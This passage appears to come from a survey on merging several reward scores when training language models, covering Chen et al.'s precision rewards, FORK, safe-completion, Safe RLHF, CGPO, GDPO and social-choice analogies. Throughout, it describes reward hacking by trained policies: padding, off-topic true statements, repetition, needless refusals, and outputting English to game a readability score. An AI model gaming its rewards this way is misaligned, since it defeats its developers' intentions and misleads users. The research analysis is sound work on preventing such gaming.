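Chen and colleagues designed a reward with this aim. Suppose an answer makes $T$ claims and the evidence supports $F$ of them. If the answer is in the required format, its reward is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{answer beats the reference answer}]$$

and otherwise it is −1. The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The second rewards detail, with diminishing returns for each extra supported claim. For the third, which they call relevance, a language-model judge compares the answer with one that the original model wrote, and the policy earns $\mu$ if the judge prefers the new one. In principle, an answer that says too little loses points for detail, and one that drifts off the question loses them for relevance.

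They then trained separate policies on different combinations of the terms. The numbers are averages over six question sets, and the win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred a policy's answers to the original model's.

| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
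| Precision, detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Training on precision alone raised precision by 24.7 points but lowered the win rate as judged by GPT-4o. The number of supported claims also rose, so the policy did not gain precision by saying less this time. The 1 in the denominator may have contributed, because it slightly favors longer answers. Three fully supported claims score 0.75, while thirty score 0.97. The lower win rate suggests that some of the extra facts had little to do with the question.

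Adding the detail term raised both precision and the number of supported claims, but the win rate dropped to 36.9%. When Chen and colleagues looked at the answers, they found that the policy had added general statements that were true but less pertinent, which raise both precision and detail. Premise 1 clearly fails here because the detail score rewarded the same trick as the precision score, and the two together encouraged more of it than precision did alone.

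Adding a relevance term instead of a detail term worked much better. The win rate rose to 54.4%, while precision stayed 23.1 points above the original model's and answers contained 23% more supported claims. Precision was only 1.6 points lower than in the run that rewarded precision alone. Chen and colleagues chose this combination for their main model, so their best-known result uses two of the three reward terms.

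With all three terms and a small weight on detail, the win rate was still above half. Raising that weight tenfold lowered it to 45.7%, even though the relevance term was still in the reward. On the table's averages, the policy with the heavier weight made 44.2 supported claims, compared with 29.0 for the policy with no detail term, which adds about 0.041 to its reward. Its win rate was 8.7 points lower and its precision 1.1 points lower, which would subtract about 0.009 and 0.011. Adding claims therefore lowered the other two scores but still raised the total reward.

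The judge for the relevance term scores the general quality of the answer as well as whether it is on topic. The win rate measures much the same thing, so it is unsurprising that adding the term improved it. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was the judge during training and the stronger GPT-4o was the judge afterwards, which makes it less likely that the policy had merely learned to exploit the weaker judge. No people rated the answers, and VeriScore measured factuality both during training and in the final tests, although with different underlying models.

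Ryu and colleagues got a larger improvement with a stricter definition of precision than Chen and colleagues use. Their reward, FORK, combines rubric coverage with precision, and a sentence counts as precise only if it is both correct and necessary. To judge necessity, a grader works out which sentences help satisfy each rubric item and divides one credit equally among them. If only one sentence explains how allergies cause coughing, it gets the full credit for that item. If the policy gives the explanation five times, each version gets a fifth, and all five may fall below the threshold for being necessary. Repetition therefore lowers the reward, whereas the coverage reward did not penalize it.

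FORK merges coverage $C$ and precision $P$ with a weighted harmonic mean,

$$r = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,C}{\beta^2 P + C}$$

where a larger $\beta$ gives coverage more weight. With $\beta = 1$, a coverage of 0.9 and a precision of 0.1 give only 0.18. The table shows the results on the medical questions, with GPT-5.4 as the judge.

| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Win rate | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
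| None (original model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | | 2,432 |
| Coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Coverage, with two general items added to the rubric | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| One judge's overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| FORK (β = 1) | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

This is good evidence for premise 1 in the case of padding. Padding raises coverage and lowers precision, and when the reward includes both, the policy mostly stops padding. FORK with $\beta = 1.25$ matched the coverage-only reward's 35.8% coverage while keeping precision at 49.0%.

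In the other rows, adding the two general items to the rubric hardly helped, even though the grader then had to check that the whole answer was necessary and factually correct, which is roughly what FORK's precision measures. The rest of a long checklist easily outweighs two more items, and a yes-or-no verdict on a whole answer gives the policy no credit for removing one bad sentence out of fifty. A second scorer therefore has to cover the right subject, measure it in fine detail, and carry enough weight.

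The overall-preference row fits the case for specialist scorers less well. In that run, one judge compared each answer with the original model's and gave a single verdict after considering coverage, necessity and correctness together. The win rate was only slightly below FORK's. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions, it was 71.6% against FORK's 74.1%, and with a different judging prompt it was slightly higher than FORK's. FORK covered more of the rubric, which is an advantage, but a single well-instructed judge also prevented most of the padding.

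In Yao and colleagues' work, one additional score helped and another did harm. Their second reward adds a score of up to 3 points for using the same words as a reference answer. A stock apology shares few words with a useful answer, so needless refusals now lose points. The share of answers that the judge flagged as gaming fell from 42.6% to 25.5% for the smallest policy, and it also fell at every larger size. The new score can't explain the whole drop, because Yao and colleagues also changed the points for refusing, from +2.0 to −0.2 on ambiguous questions.

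Their third reward adds points for naming things visible in the image and deducts points for words that appear in neither the reference answer nor a list of visible objects. It was meant to make the policy look at the image, but gaming rose by between 2.2 and 3.4 points at all four model sizes. A policy can name a knife and a table without understanding what the image shows, so the new score added another way to game the reward. When a large vision model judged whether answers to questions about charts drew on the image, gaming fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. The tasks were different, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it is consistent with simple word matching being the problem.

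The oldest and simplest counterexample comes from *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation* (Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues, 2023), which trained T5-large, a model with 0.7 billion parameters, to explain its answers to questions. The paper's method, MARIO, uses several scores at once, but a side experiment rewarded factuality alone. The factuality score was the probability a larger model gave to "yes" when asked whether the explanation was correct. When the question was whether a snow leopard can swim, the trained model repeated a true statement that didn't explain the answer: "The snow leopard is a cat. The snow leopard is a cat."

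They then added a score for lexical diversity. It takes the share of two-word sequences in the text that are distinct, does the same for three-word and four-word sequences, and multiplies the three results. For the snow leopard explanation this gives

$$\frac{6}{11} \times \frac{6}{10} \times \frac{6}{9} \approx 0.22,$$

while the same sentence written once gets a perfect 1. The new score therefore does penalize repetition, just as premise 1 requires. But the policy found another trick. Asked whether someone on Venus would be unlikely to experience hypothermia, it explained only that hypothermia is a condition in which the body can't produce enough heat. The explanation repeats nothing, contains little that could be false, and never gets to Venus.

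Ramnath and colleagues give examples, not rates, and both their model and their factuality scorer were weak by today's standards, but the logic doesn't depend on the size of the model. Factuality and diversity scores both favor a short, safe statement, and neither depends on whether the explanation leads to an answer. MARIO's main version includes a score for how much more likely another model is to answer correctly when given the explanation. It also rewards plausibility, diversity and correct final answers. Across five sets of questions, human raters compared its explanations with those of a model that had imitated GPT-3's explanations without this further training, and they preferred only MARIO's in 67 to 83% of cases.

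Premise 1 therefore holds for some tricks and pairs of scores but not others. Coverage and precision work against each other when a policy pads its answers, but precision and detail reinforce each other when it drifts off the question. Flattery may raise helpfulness without changing factuality or safety, which is enough to raise the combined reward. The successes also involved some hindsight, because Chen and colleagues knew about drifting when they added relevance, and Ryu and colleagues knew about padding when they designed FORK. A second scorer that stops a known trick is useful, but the snow leopard experiment shows how a policy can move on to a trick that its developers haven't seen yet.

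### What happens to qualities without a scorer?

Factuality, safety and helpfulness don't cover everything people want from an answer. They may also want it to be brief, original, candid about uncertainty or suitable for a child. Premise 2 matters because there is a theoretical reason to expect that training will often change these other qualities.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied a person who gives an AI system an incomplete description of what they want. The person values $L$ features of the world, but the reward depends on only $J < L$ of them. Because resources are limited, the system can eventually increase one feature only by reducing another. An optimizer will then take resources from the features missing from the reward, because reducing them doesn't lower its reward. The paper gives the necessary and sufficient conditions under which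 continuing to optimize any incomplete reward drives the person's overall utility arbitrarily low.

A small example shows how this works. Suppose a model has 12 units of effort to divide among factuality, safety, helpfulness and candor about uncertainty, and the value of an answer is the sum of the natural logarithms of the four amounts. The best division is 3 units each. The reward includes only the first three qualities, so it rises as the model moves effort away from candor:

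| Effort on candor | Effort on each of the others | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.00 | 3.30 | 4.39 |
| 1 | 3.67 | 3.90 | 3.90 |
| 0.1 | 3.97 | 4.13 | 1.83 |
| 0.01 | 4.00 | 4.16 | −0.45 |

From the second row to the last, the reward rises by only 0.26, while the true value falls by more than 4. The last bit of effort adds very little to the three qualities with scorers, but taking it away from candor does a lot of harm. Adding two more scorers would not help if neither measured candor.

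The result depends on the assumptions that more of each feature, including helpfulness, is always better and that the features compete for the same resources. It also depends on the optimizer continuing for as long as it can raise the reward, and on unlimited damage being possible when a feature that isn't in the reward is lost. The damage would be limited if the value in the example were the sum of square roots instead of logarithms, because removing all effort from candor would then reduce it only from 6.93 to 6. One referee's summary of the theorem, in the NeurIPS reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), was roughly that an optimal agent will do arbitrarily badly if some part of the space of outcomes is arbitrarily bad. The meta-review also mentions a concern about whether the results apply to current real-world settings.

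That concern is reasonable for language models. Resources such as answer length and network capacity are limited, but nobody has shown that all the qualities of an answer compete for them. Training also stops long before the reward reaches its maximum. The theorem is better read as a warning about the direction in which optimization pushes than as a forecast of how much damage a particular training run will do.

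Some evidence from real models is consistent with this prediction. Developers train reasoning models largely on tasks such as mathematics and code, and reward correct final answers. Chen and colleagues compared two of these models with versions without this training on open-ended factual questions. DeepSeek-R1's precision was 44.7%, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B scored 38.3%, compared with 51.4% for Qwen2.5-32B. In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) found the same pattern on three other benchmarks with twelve models, some of which had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. They also examined 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 got right and DeepSeek-R1 got wrong, and traced most of the errors to incorrect reasoning steps. A reward for the final answer alone doesn't penalize such steps when the answer is still correct.

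These comparisons are suggestive but not controlled, because the models in each pair differ in more than their rewards. Li and Ng responded by adding a scorer for the missing quality. They check each sentence of the reasoning against supplied evidence and give it 1 point if the evidence supports it, 0 if the evidence is neutral and −1 if the evidence contradicts it. They then add the average of these points to the score for the final answer. They report fewer hallucinations and better results in mathematics.

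Developers can't do this for every quality. People care about too many aspects of the world to list them all for a robot, according to the supplement to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper, *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore consider two remedies that don't need a complete list from the start. The first makes the reward depend on the full state of the world, for example by discouraging changes to anything the person hasn't mentioned. The KL penalty is a crude analogue, since it discourages drift of every kind. The second lets the person revise the reward during training. Chen and colleagues did something similar by hand when they noticed answers drifting and added a relevance term.

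Leaving out a scorer doesn't always do harm. FORK's reward has no term for safety, yet GPT-5.4 rated the trained model's answers 6.06 out of 7 for safety, up from 5.46 before training. Training with the coverage-only reward lowered the rating to 4.98. In medicine, removing false and unnecessary advice probably makes an answer safer, which would explain why FORK's reward improved safety instead of reducing it. Ryu and colleagues could detect the two rewards' different effects on safety only because they had a judge rate it outside the reward.

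## Rules for merging the scores

Premise 3, that a low score counts, depends on the formula that merges the scores. FORK's harmonic mean satisfies it, but under a plain average the policy could have made up for poor precision with good coverage.

Suppose a policy writes three answers to the same question, and three specialist scorers rate each one from 0 to 1:

| Answer | Factuality | Safety | Helpfulness |
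|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced answer | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Fluent fabrication | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Refusal | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The refusal gets full marks for factuality because it makes no false claims. Most users presumably want the balanced answer, but several common rules don't rank it first.

### Weighted sums

The simplest rule multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results:

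$$r = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + \dots + w_K s_K$$

Sparrow's reward was a sum, as was the reward Wu and colleagues used for factual questions. *MR. Judge* (2025), which trains a model to compare answers to questions about images, gives a weight of 0.9 to choosing the right answer and 0.1 to using the required format.

When the scores are added, a point of factuality is worth the same number of points of helpfulness, however low either score is. A high score on one quality can therefore compensate for a low score on another. With equal weights, the balanced answer gets 0.70 and the other two each get 0.73.

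Different weights can fix this example but not the general problem. If the weights add up to 1, the fabrication scores 1 minus 0.8 times the factuality weight, and the refusal scores 1 minus 0.8 times the helpfulness weight. Both fall below the balanced answer's 0.7 if each of those weights is above 0.375. That leaves less than 0.25 for safety, so a dangerous answer that scores 0.2 on safety and 1.0 on the other two would get more than 0.8. Ranking the balanced answer above all three flawed ones would require every weight to exceed 0.375, which is impossible if they add up to 1.

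ArmoRM's second network sets the weights $g_k$ according to the prompt $x$:

$$r(x,y) = g_1(x)\,s_1(x,y) + \dots + g_K(x)\,s_K(x,y)$$

This helps when the prompt shows which quality is at risk. For example, a question about explosives can get a high safety weight. But all answers to one prompt share the same weights, so the argument above still applies to them.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, object that a network of this kind needs extra training and hides how much each score matters. They propose a fixed formula that gives less weight to safety rules with widely spread ratings. They chose ten rules, one of them on preventing discrimination, and had Llama3-70B-Instruct rate the answers in about 70,000 pairs on each. For every rule, they then computed the entropy of its ratings and turned it into a weight:

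$$H_k = -\sum_z p_k(z)\log p_k(z), \qquad w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}}$$

Here $p_k(z)$ is the share of answers that received the rating $z$ on rule $k$. Entropy is zero when every answer gets the same rating and highest when all ratings are equally common. A rule that uses five ratings equally often has an entropy of 1.61. A rule that gives 90% of answers the same rating and spreads the rest evenly over the other four has an entropy of 0.46. With the default $\tau = 2$, the second rule gets about 1.8 times as much weight as the first.

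ENCORE penalizes rules with higher entropy because they agreed less often with people's choices on two sets of human preferences. Across the ten rules, the correlations between entropy and agreement were −0.84 and −0.96. On RewardBench's safety pairs, ENCORE ranked 88.5% correctly, compared with 85.5% for equal weights and 86.0% for a weighting network like ArmoRM's. With a different base model, ENCORE ranked 83.1% correctly and equal weights 77.7%.

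That gain is useful and takes little computation, but the experiment measured only the ranking of finished answers and did not train a policy. All ten rules concern safety, so the experiment also doesn't show how to weigh safety against helpfulness. And low entropy doesn't guarantee accuracy. A scorer that gives almost every answer a 5 and occasionally gives a 1 at random has low entropy and would get a large weight.

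### The minimum and the product

The minimum removes compensation entirely:

$$r = \min(s_1, \dots, s_K)$$

The balanced answer now gets 0.7 and the other two get 0.2. The rule assumes that an answer is only as good as its worst quality, and that 0.7 for safety means the same as 0.7 for factuality. Its drawback is that improving any score except the lowest doesn't raise the reward.

The product is a compromise:

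$$r = s_1 \times s_2 \times \dots \times s_K$$

The product is 0.343 for the balanced answer and 0.2 for the other two. One score can still compensate for another, because doubling one offsets halving another. But the product rises most when an answer's lowest score improves. Raising the refusal's helpfulness by 0.1 adds 0.1 to its reward, while lowering its factuality by 0.1 subtracts only 0.02.

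OpenAI multiplied the scores in the safety training of GPT-5, according to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025). It had trained earlier models to judge the user's intent and then either comply or refuse, which worked badly for requests that could be innocent or dangerous. For example, OpenAI's o3 gave full specifications when asked for the battery type, current and wiring needed to ignite a firework compound from a distance, but refused when the user asked for the same information in slightly more suspicious words.

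The newer method, which OpenAI calls safe-completion, scores the answer instead. For each safety-related prompt, the reward is

$$r = h \times s$$

where $h$ is helpfulness and $s$ is safety, both between 0 and 1. A severe violation of OpenAI's content policy gets $s = 0$ and therefore earns nothing, however helpful it is. Minor violations get intermediate values. A bare refusal earns little because $h$ is low, but a refusal that gives its reasons and offers safe alternatives can earn much more, since the helpfulness scorer counts this as indirect help. GPT-5 declined to give the ignition specifications and suggested safety standards, manufacturers' data sheets and certified firing systems.

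Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the model trained to refuse. The reviewers found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. GPT-5 had a similar lead over o3, though those two models differ in many other ways.

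The controlled comparison is good evidence for the method as a whole but weaker evidence for multiplication, because the method also changed the examples that the model imitated before reinforcement learning, and no version added the same two scores instead. The formula also has no factuality term, so it would give the fluent fabrication 1.0 and the balanced answer 0.49.

A product needs scores with a meaningful zero, which ordinary reward models don't have. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, solve this by comparing each answer with a reference answer:

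$$u(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \sigma\big(r_k(x,y) - r_k^{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, each $\sigma(\cdot)$ is the probability that people would prefer the answer to the reference on quality $k$. Wang and colleagues count an answer as good on a quality if it beats the reference. If judgments of the separate qualities are independent once the prompt and answer are fixed, the product of the probabilities is the chance that the answer is good on all of them. The sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of that product. If the scores in the three-answer example are these probabilities, the sum is −1.07 for the balanced answer and −1.61 for each of the other two.

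In their example, one answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two qualities, and another has chances of 45% and 99%. The raw reward-model scores add up to the same total for both. Multiplying the chances gives 0.81 for the first answer and 0.45 for the second, so the transformed reward clearly favors the first.

The transformation also flattens each score once an answer is well above the reference, so a policy gains little by pushing a high score higher. Wang and colleagues tested this by training a small PaLM 2 model to be helpful and harmless, comparing their rule with the best weighted sum from nine settings. They counted how often an answer beat the starting model's median on both qualities. The transformed sum did better, and its lead was largest when the policy had moved far from the starting model. A larger reward model trained on the same preference data judged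 the answers, so it may have shared some of the training scorers' errors.

The independence assumption is questionable too. If two scorers both respond to a confident tone, their scores are not independent evidence. The formula also still requires setting priorities, because lowering the reference for one quality makes it easier to satisfy and shifts training toward the others. For reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile of the starting model's answers because the best weighted sum had slightly favored helpfulness.

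### Limits, switches and vetoes

Developers can also maximize one score while requiring the others to reach a minimum. The minimums matter at least as much as the form of the rule. In the example, a rule that maximizes helpfulness and requires safety of at least 0.8 excludes the balanced answer and selects the fabrication. Requiring factuality of at least 0.8 as well leaves only the refusal. With both minimums at 0.6, the rule selects the balanced answer.

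Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, train one model to score helpfulness, $R$, and another to score harm, $C$. Human labels fix the zero point of the harm score, so that harmful answers should score above zero and harmless ones below. Ideally, every answer would have $C \le 0$. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, they limit the average instead:

$$\text{maximize} \quad \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] + d \le 0$$

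The constant $d$ controls how strict the limit is. Training then pushes the policy to increase

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[C] + d\big)$$

while adjusting $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier. Ji and colleagues use the same approach and give the update as

$$\ln \lambda_{\text{new}} = \ln \lambda + \alpha \lambda J_C$$

where $J_C$ is the amount by which average harm exceeds the limit and $\alpha$ sets the speed of adjustment. The penalty grows while answers are too harmful and shrinks once they meet the limit. At any given moment the reward is still a weighted sum, but the developer chooses the limit and the algorithm searches for the weight.

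Dai and colleagues compared the adjustable weight with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The very low and very high weights improved one quality at the other's expense, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable one when GPT-4 judged the answers. Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The later rounds also added prompts that people wrote to provoke harmful answers, so the drop can't be attributed to the constraint alone.

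A limit on the average still allows a form of compensation, because very safe answers can make up for dangerous ones. Suppose, similarly, that factuality must average at least 0.6 and training otherwise maximizes helpfulness. A policy that always gives the balanced answer averages 0.70 for helpfulness. Giving the fabrication one time in five raises that to 0.76 and lowers average factuality to exactly 0.6, so this is the best policy the limit permits.

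Later methods try to close this gap. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two of them. HC-RLHF requires high confidence that the policy meets the safety limit, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of harm scores. Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) use constraints for a different purpose, to keep training from pushing a score past the point where it stops tracking quality. Wang and colleagues note that finding that point requires querying the true measure.

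Meta's Llama 2 chat models, released in 2023, used a switch between a safety score and a helpfulness score:

$$r = \begin{cases} s_{\text{safety}} & \text{if the prompt is marked as risky or } s_{\text{safety}} < 0.15 \\ s_{\text{help}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The rule assumes that only one quality matters at a time. On an ordinary prompt, all three example answers pass the safety threshold, so the fabrication wins on helpfulness. On a risky prompt, the fabrication and the refusal tie on safety. Factuality does not separately affect the result in either case.

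Meta researchers later proposed a mixture of judges. Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Perfect Blend*, first sort prompts into tasks such as general chat, mathematics and harmful requests. Each task gets its own reward model and its own set of pass-or-fail judges, some of them exact checkers and others language models. In one version of the method, called CGPO, the reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\bar{y})\big) & \text{if the answer passes every judge} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

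where $\bar{y}$ is a baseline answer to the same prompt. For general chat, one judge checks factuality and another checks for needless refusals. The fabrication should fail the first check and the refusal the second, so the balanced answer wins if it passes both. A factuality judge that required 0.8 would fail the balanced answer as well.

Xu and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on five tasks. CGPO beat PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, by 7.4% on a chat benchmark and 5% on a coding benchmark. CGPO also had exact checkers for mathematics and code, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the vetoes. Even with vetoes, CGPO still multiplies each task's update by a chosen weight before adding the updates together.

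### Giving every score the same influence

Under GRPO, a score that varies a lot within a group affects the update more than one that barely varies, even when both have a weight of 1. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove that when the scores are uncorrelated and the groups are very large, the correlation between a score and GRPO's advantage equals that score's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. For two scores with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98.

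They saw the effect when training models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One score measured accuracy, and the other, which varied more, measured readability. A Llama model trained with ordinary GRPO learned to avoid difficult Japanese words by not writing Japanese at all, and one of its English outputs scored 0.99 for readability.

Their remedy is to standardize each score within the group before adding:

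$$A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{s_{k,i} - \text{mean}(s_k)}{\text{std}(s_k)}$$

Here $s_{k,i}$ is the score of answer $i$ on quality $k$. Both correlations in the example become 0.71. GPT-4o-mini preferred the resulting Llama model's translations to the original model's in 68.8% of comparisons, compared with 35.6% for the model trained with ordinary GRPO.

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) use the same formula and then standardize the totals across the whole training batch, which keeps updates from growing as developers add scores. They wanted to prevent a different loss of information. Suppose two answers each get two yes-or-no scores. GRPO gives the better answer the same advantage whether it passes one more check than the other or two more. GDPO gives it twice as much in the second case. In five runs of training a small model to call software tools, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and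 80.7% correctly formatted calls, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. Other researchers soon adopted the method, for example to train language-model judges in *JudgePanel* (2026) and to turn symbolic music into programs in *Decomposer* (2026).

Even when the scorers have equal influence, a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. Before the final batch step in the three-answer example, the balanced answer gets −1.01 and the other two get 0.51 each. The safety scores are close together, so dividing by their small standard deviation magnifies the balanced answer's disadvantage. If every answer is harmless and the safety scores differ only through noise, that noise has as much influence as factuality.

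Standardizing also makes the ranking depend on which other answers the policy writes. Suppose two more answers join the group, each with 0.7 for factuality and helpfulness but 0 for safety. They widen the spread of safety scores, so the balanced answer's disadvantage on safety counts for less. It now gets 0.66, ahead of 0.55 for both the fabrication and the refusal, although none of the original scores has changed.

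### Comparing the rules

| Rule | First in the example | Can a high score make up for a low one? | Effect of changing one score's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | Fabrication and refusal | Yes | Changes its influence |
| Minimum | Balanced | No | Can change which score is lowest |
| Product | Balanced | Partly | None from multiplying, but adding a constant matters |
| Log-sigmoid sum | Balanced | Partly | None from adding a constant, but multiplying matters |
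| Limit on safety (0.8) | Fabrication | Not below the limit, if it applies to each answer | None if the limit changes too |
| Llama 2's switch | Fabrication on ordinary prompts | Not below the threshold | Affects training when the reward switches between scores |
| CGPO's judges | Balanced, if it passes | Not after a failed check | None if the pass marks change too |
| GDPO and MO-GRPO | Depends on the group | Yes | None |

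Rules that resist compensation often give the policy less to learn from. If every answer in a group has a factuality score of 0, the minimum and the product are 0 for all of them. GRPO then has no differences to learn from, even if some answers are much closer to the truth in ways the scorer doesn't detect. CGPO has the same problem when every answer fails a judge. One of its variants falls back on the baseline answer if that answer passes, and otherwise skips the prompt. A sum nearly always gives a signal, though the signal may favor a flawed answer. OpenAI's graded safety score helps because it scores a minor violation higher than a severe one.

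The same merging rules let one faulty scorer reject good answers. If the safety scorer wrongly gives the balanced answer 0.1, its mean falls from 0.70 to 0.50, but its minimum falls to 0.1 and its product to 0.049. The risk grows with the number of scorers. Sparrow had 23 rules. If each had an independent 2% chance of wrongly failing a good answer, a system that required a pass on all 23 would reject 37% of good answers. Sparrow averaged its rule scores, so a single false alarm had far less effect.

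No rule in the table protects against a scorer that wrongly gives a high score. If the factuality scorer gives the fabrication 1.0, the fabrication has perfect scores and gets a combined reward at least as high as any other answer's.

### Who should set the weights

Weights express how much of one quality a developer will give up for another. A weight of 0.5 on factuality and 0.25 on helpfulness means accepting a 0.1 drop in factuality whenever helpfulness rises by more than 0.2. That trade-off might suit a brainstorming tool but be unacceptable in a medical one. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* argues that competing human goals have "no natural scalarization", meaning no obvious way to turn them into one number. Its method maximizes one goal while keeping the others above adjustable minimums, which someone still has to choose.

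The scorers also contain value judgments, which can change while the formula $h \times s$ stays the same. OpenAI used to count nearly any advice on wrongdoing as a violation. For safe-completion training, it changed the standard to whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to harm, so a broad overview of car thieves' methods is now acceptable.

Changing a weight may not have the effect a developer intends. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 to solve math problems within 4,000 tokens, or pieces of text. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length. Reducing it to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers ran over the limit, and the rate clearly rose only at 0.25. Keeping answers short was so much easier than solving the problems that the model learned it first almost regardless of the weight.

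Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of answers over the length limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much users value short answers.

In practice the developer usually sets the weights. Xu and colleagues say that developers often do this by intuition and that the results don't carry over well to other settings. Developers can test the effects of their choices and are responsible for the product, which is a reason to let them decide, but those choices affect many people who had no say. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and trained a model on the result. This gave the public influence over the principles, though not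 over numerical weights. Developers could also let users choose their own trade-offs within limits, since a novelist and a nurse may reasonably want different trade-offs.

When people must share one model, combining their preferences is a problem in social choice, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into a decision. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues argued in 2024 that AI developers should use this field to decide who gives them feedback and how to combine it. Bakker and colleagues had already adapted social welfare functions, which turn individual preferences into a measure of collective benefit, to find statements that people with different opinions could accept.

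These merging rules closely resemble welfare functions, which combine benefits to different people. Adding scores matches the utilitarian rule of adding people's benefits, taking the lowest score matches the rule that favors the worst-off person, and multiplying scores resembles the solution to bargaining problems that John Nash proposed in 1950, which multiplies people's gains. The comparison is limited because scorers, unlike people, have no claim to fair treatment. Giving a factuality scorer a weight of 0.1 isn't unfair to the scorer, though it may harm users.

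Social choice theory also shows that every method of combining rankings has drawbacks. If three people rank answers A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority voting produces no consistent ranking. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking and also respect unanimous preferences, prevent any one person from always deciding, and keep the order of two options independent of how people rank a third.

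Numerical scores can avoid Arrow's result, but only if a point means the same thing for every scorer, which reward models don't guarantee. Standardizing the scores imposes a common scale but violates Arrow's last condition. In the example, including two dangerous answers that nobody should choose changed the order of the balanced answer and the fabrication.

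## Gaming that comes from the merging itself

A merging rule determines which answer earns the highest reward, but training also depends on how easily the policy can produce each kind of answer. A model that solves one problem in ten can learn almost immediately to keep every answer short, so a reward for correctness and brevity will at first mostly reinforce brevity. Several studies from 2026 test whether this can spoil training even when every scorer is accurate.

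Li and colleagues, who restated the definition of hackability for language models, call this failure multi-reward hacking. Let $J_f(\pi)$ be the average merged reward of a policy $\pi$, and $J^*(\pi)$ its average true reward. A merged reward has the fault if, for every policy $\pi_f$ that maximizes it, some other policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$J_f(\pi_f) > J_f(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J^*(\pi_f) < J^*(\pi).$$

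A reward is hackable if it puts any two policies in the wrong order. Multi-reward hacking requires one of those two to be the policy with the highest merged reward, which an ideal optimizer would find. The merged reward can have this fault even if each scorer works exactly as its developer intended.

### A model with two scores

Li and colleagues analyze a simple case with two scorers that each give 0 or 1. One checks the main goal, such as a correct answer, and the other checks an extra, such as a short answer. The policy can give up, take a shortcut or make a real attempt. A shortcut or a real attempt has chance $c$ of being both correct and short. When a real attempt isn't both, it has chance $p$ of still being correct.

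| Strategy | Correct and short | Only correct | Only short | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shortcut | $c$ | 0 | $1-c$ | 0 |
| Real attempt | $c$ | $(1-c)p$ | 0 | $(1-c)(1-p)$ |

A symmetric merging rule treats the two scores alike, so an answer that is only correct earns the same reward, $m$, as one that is only short. Let $b$ be the reward for neither and $h$ the reward for both, with $b < m \le h$. The average rewards are

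$$\text{shortcut: } \; ch + (1-c)m, \qquad \text{real attempt: } \; ch + (1-c)\big(pm + (1-p)b\big),$$

and subtracting the second from the first gives

$$(1-c)(1-p)(m-b).$$

This is positive unless $c$ or $p$ equals 1. The shortcut always earns at least one point, while a real attempt sometimes earns none.

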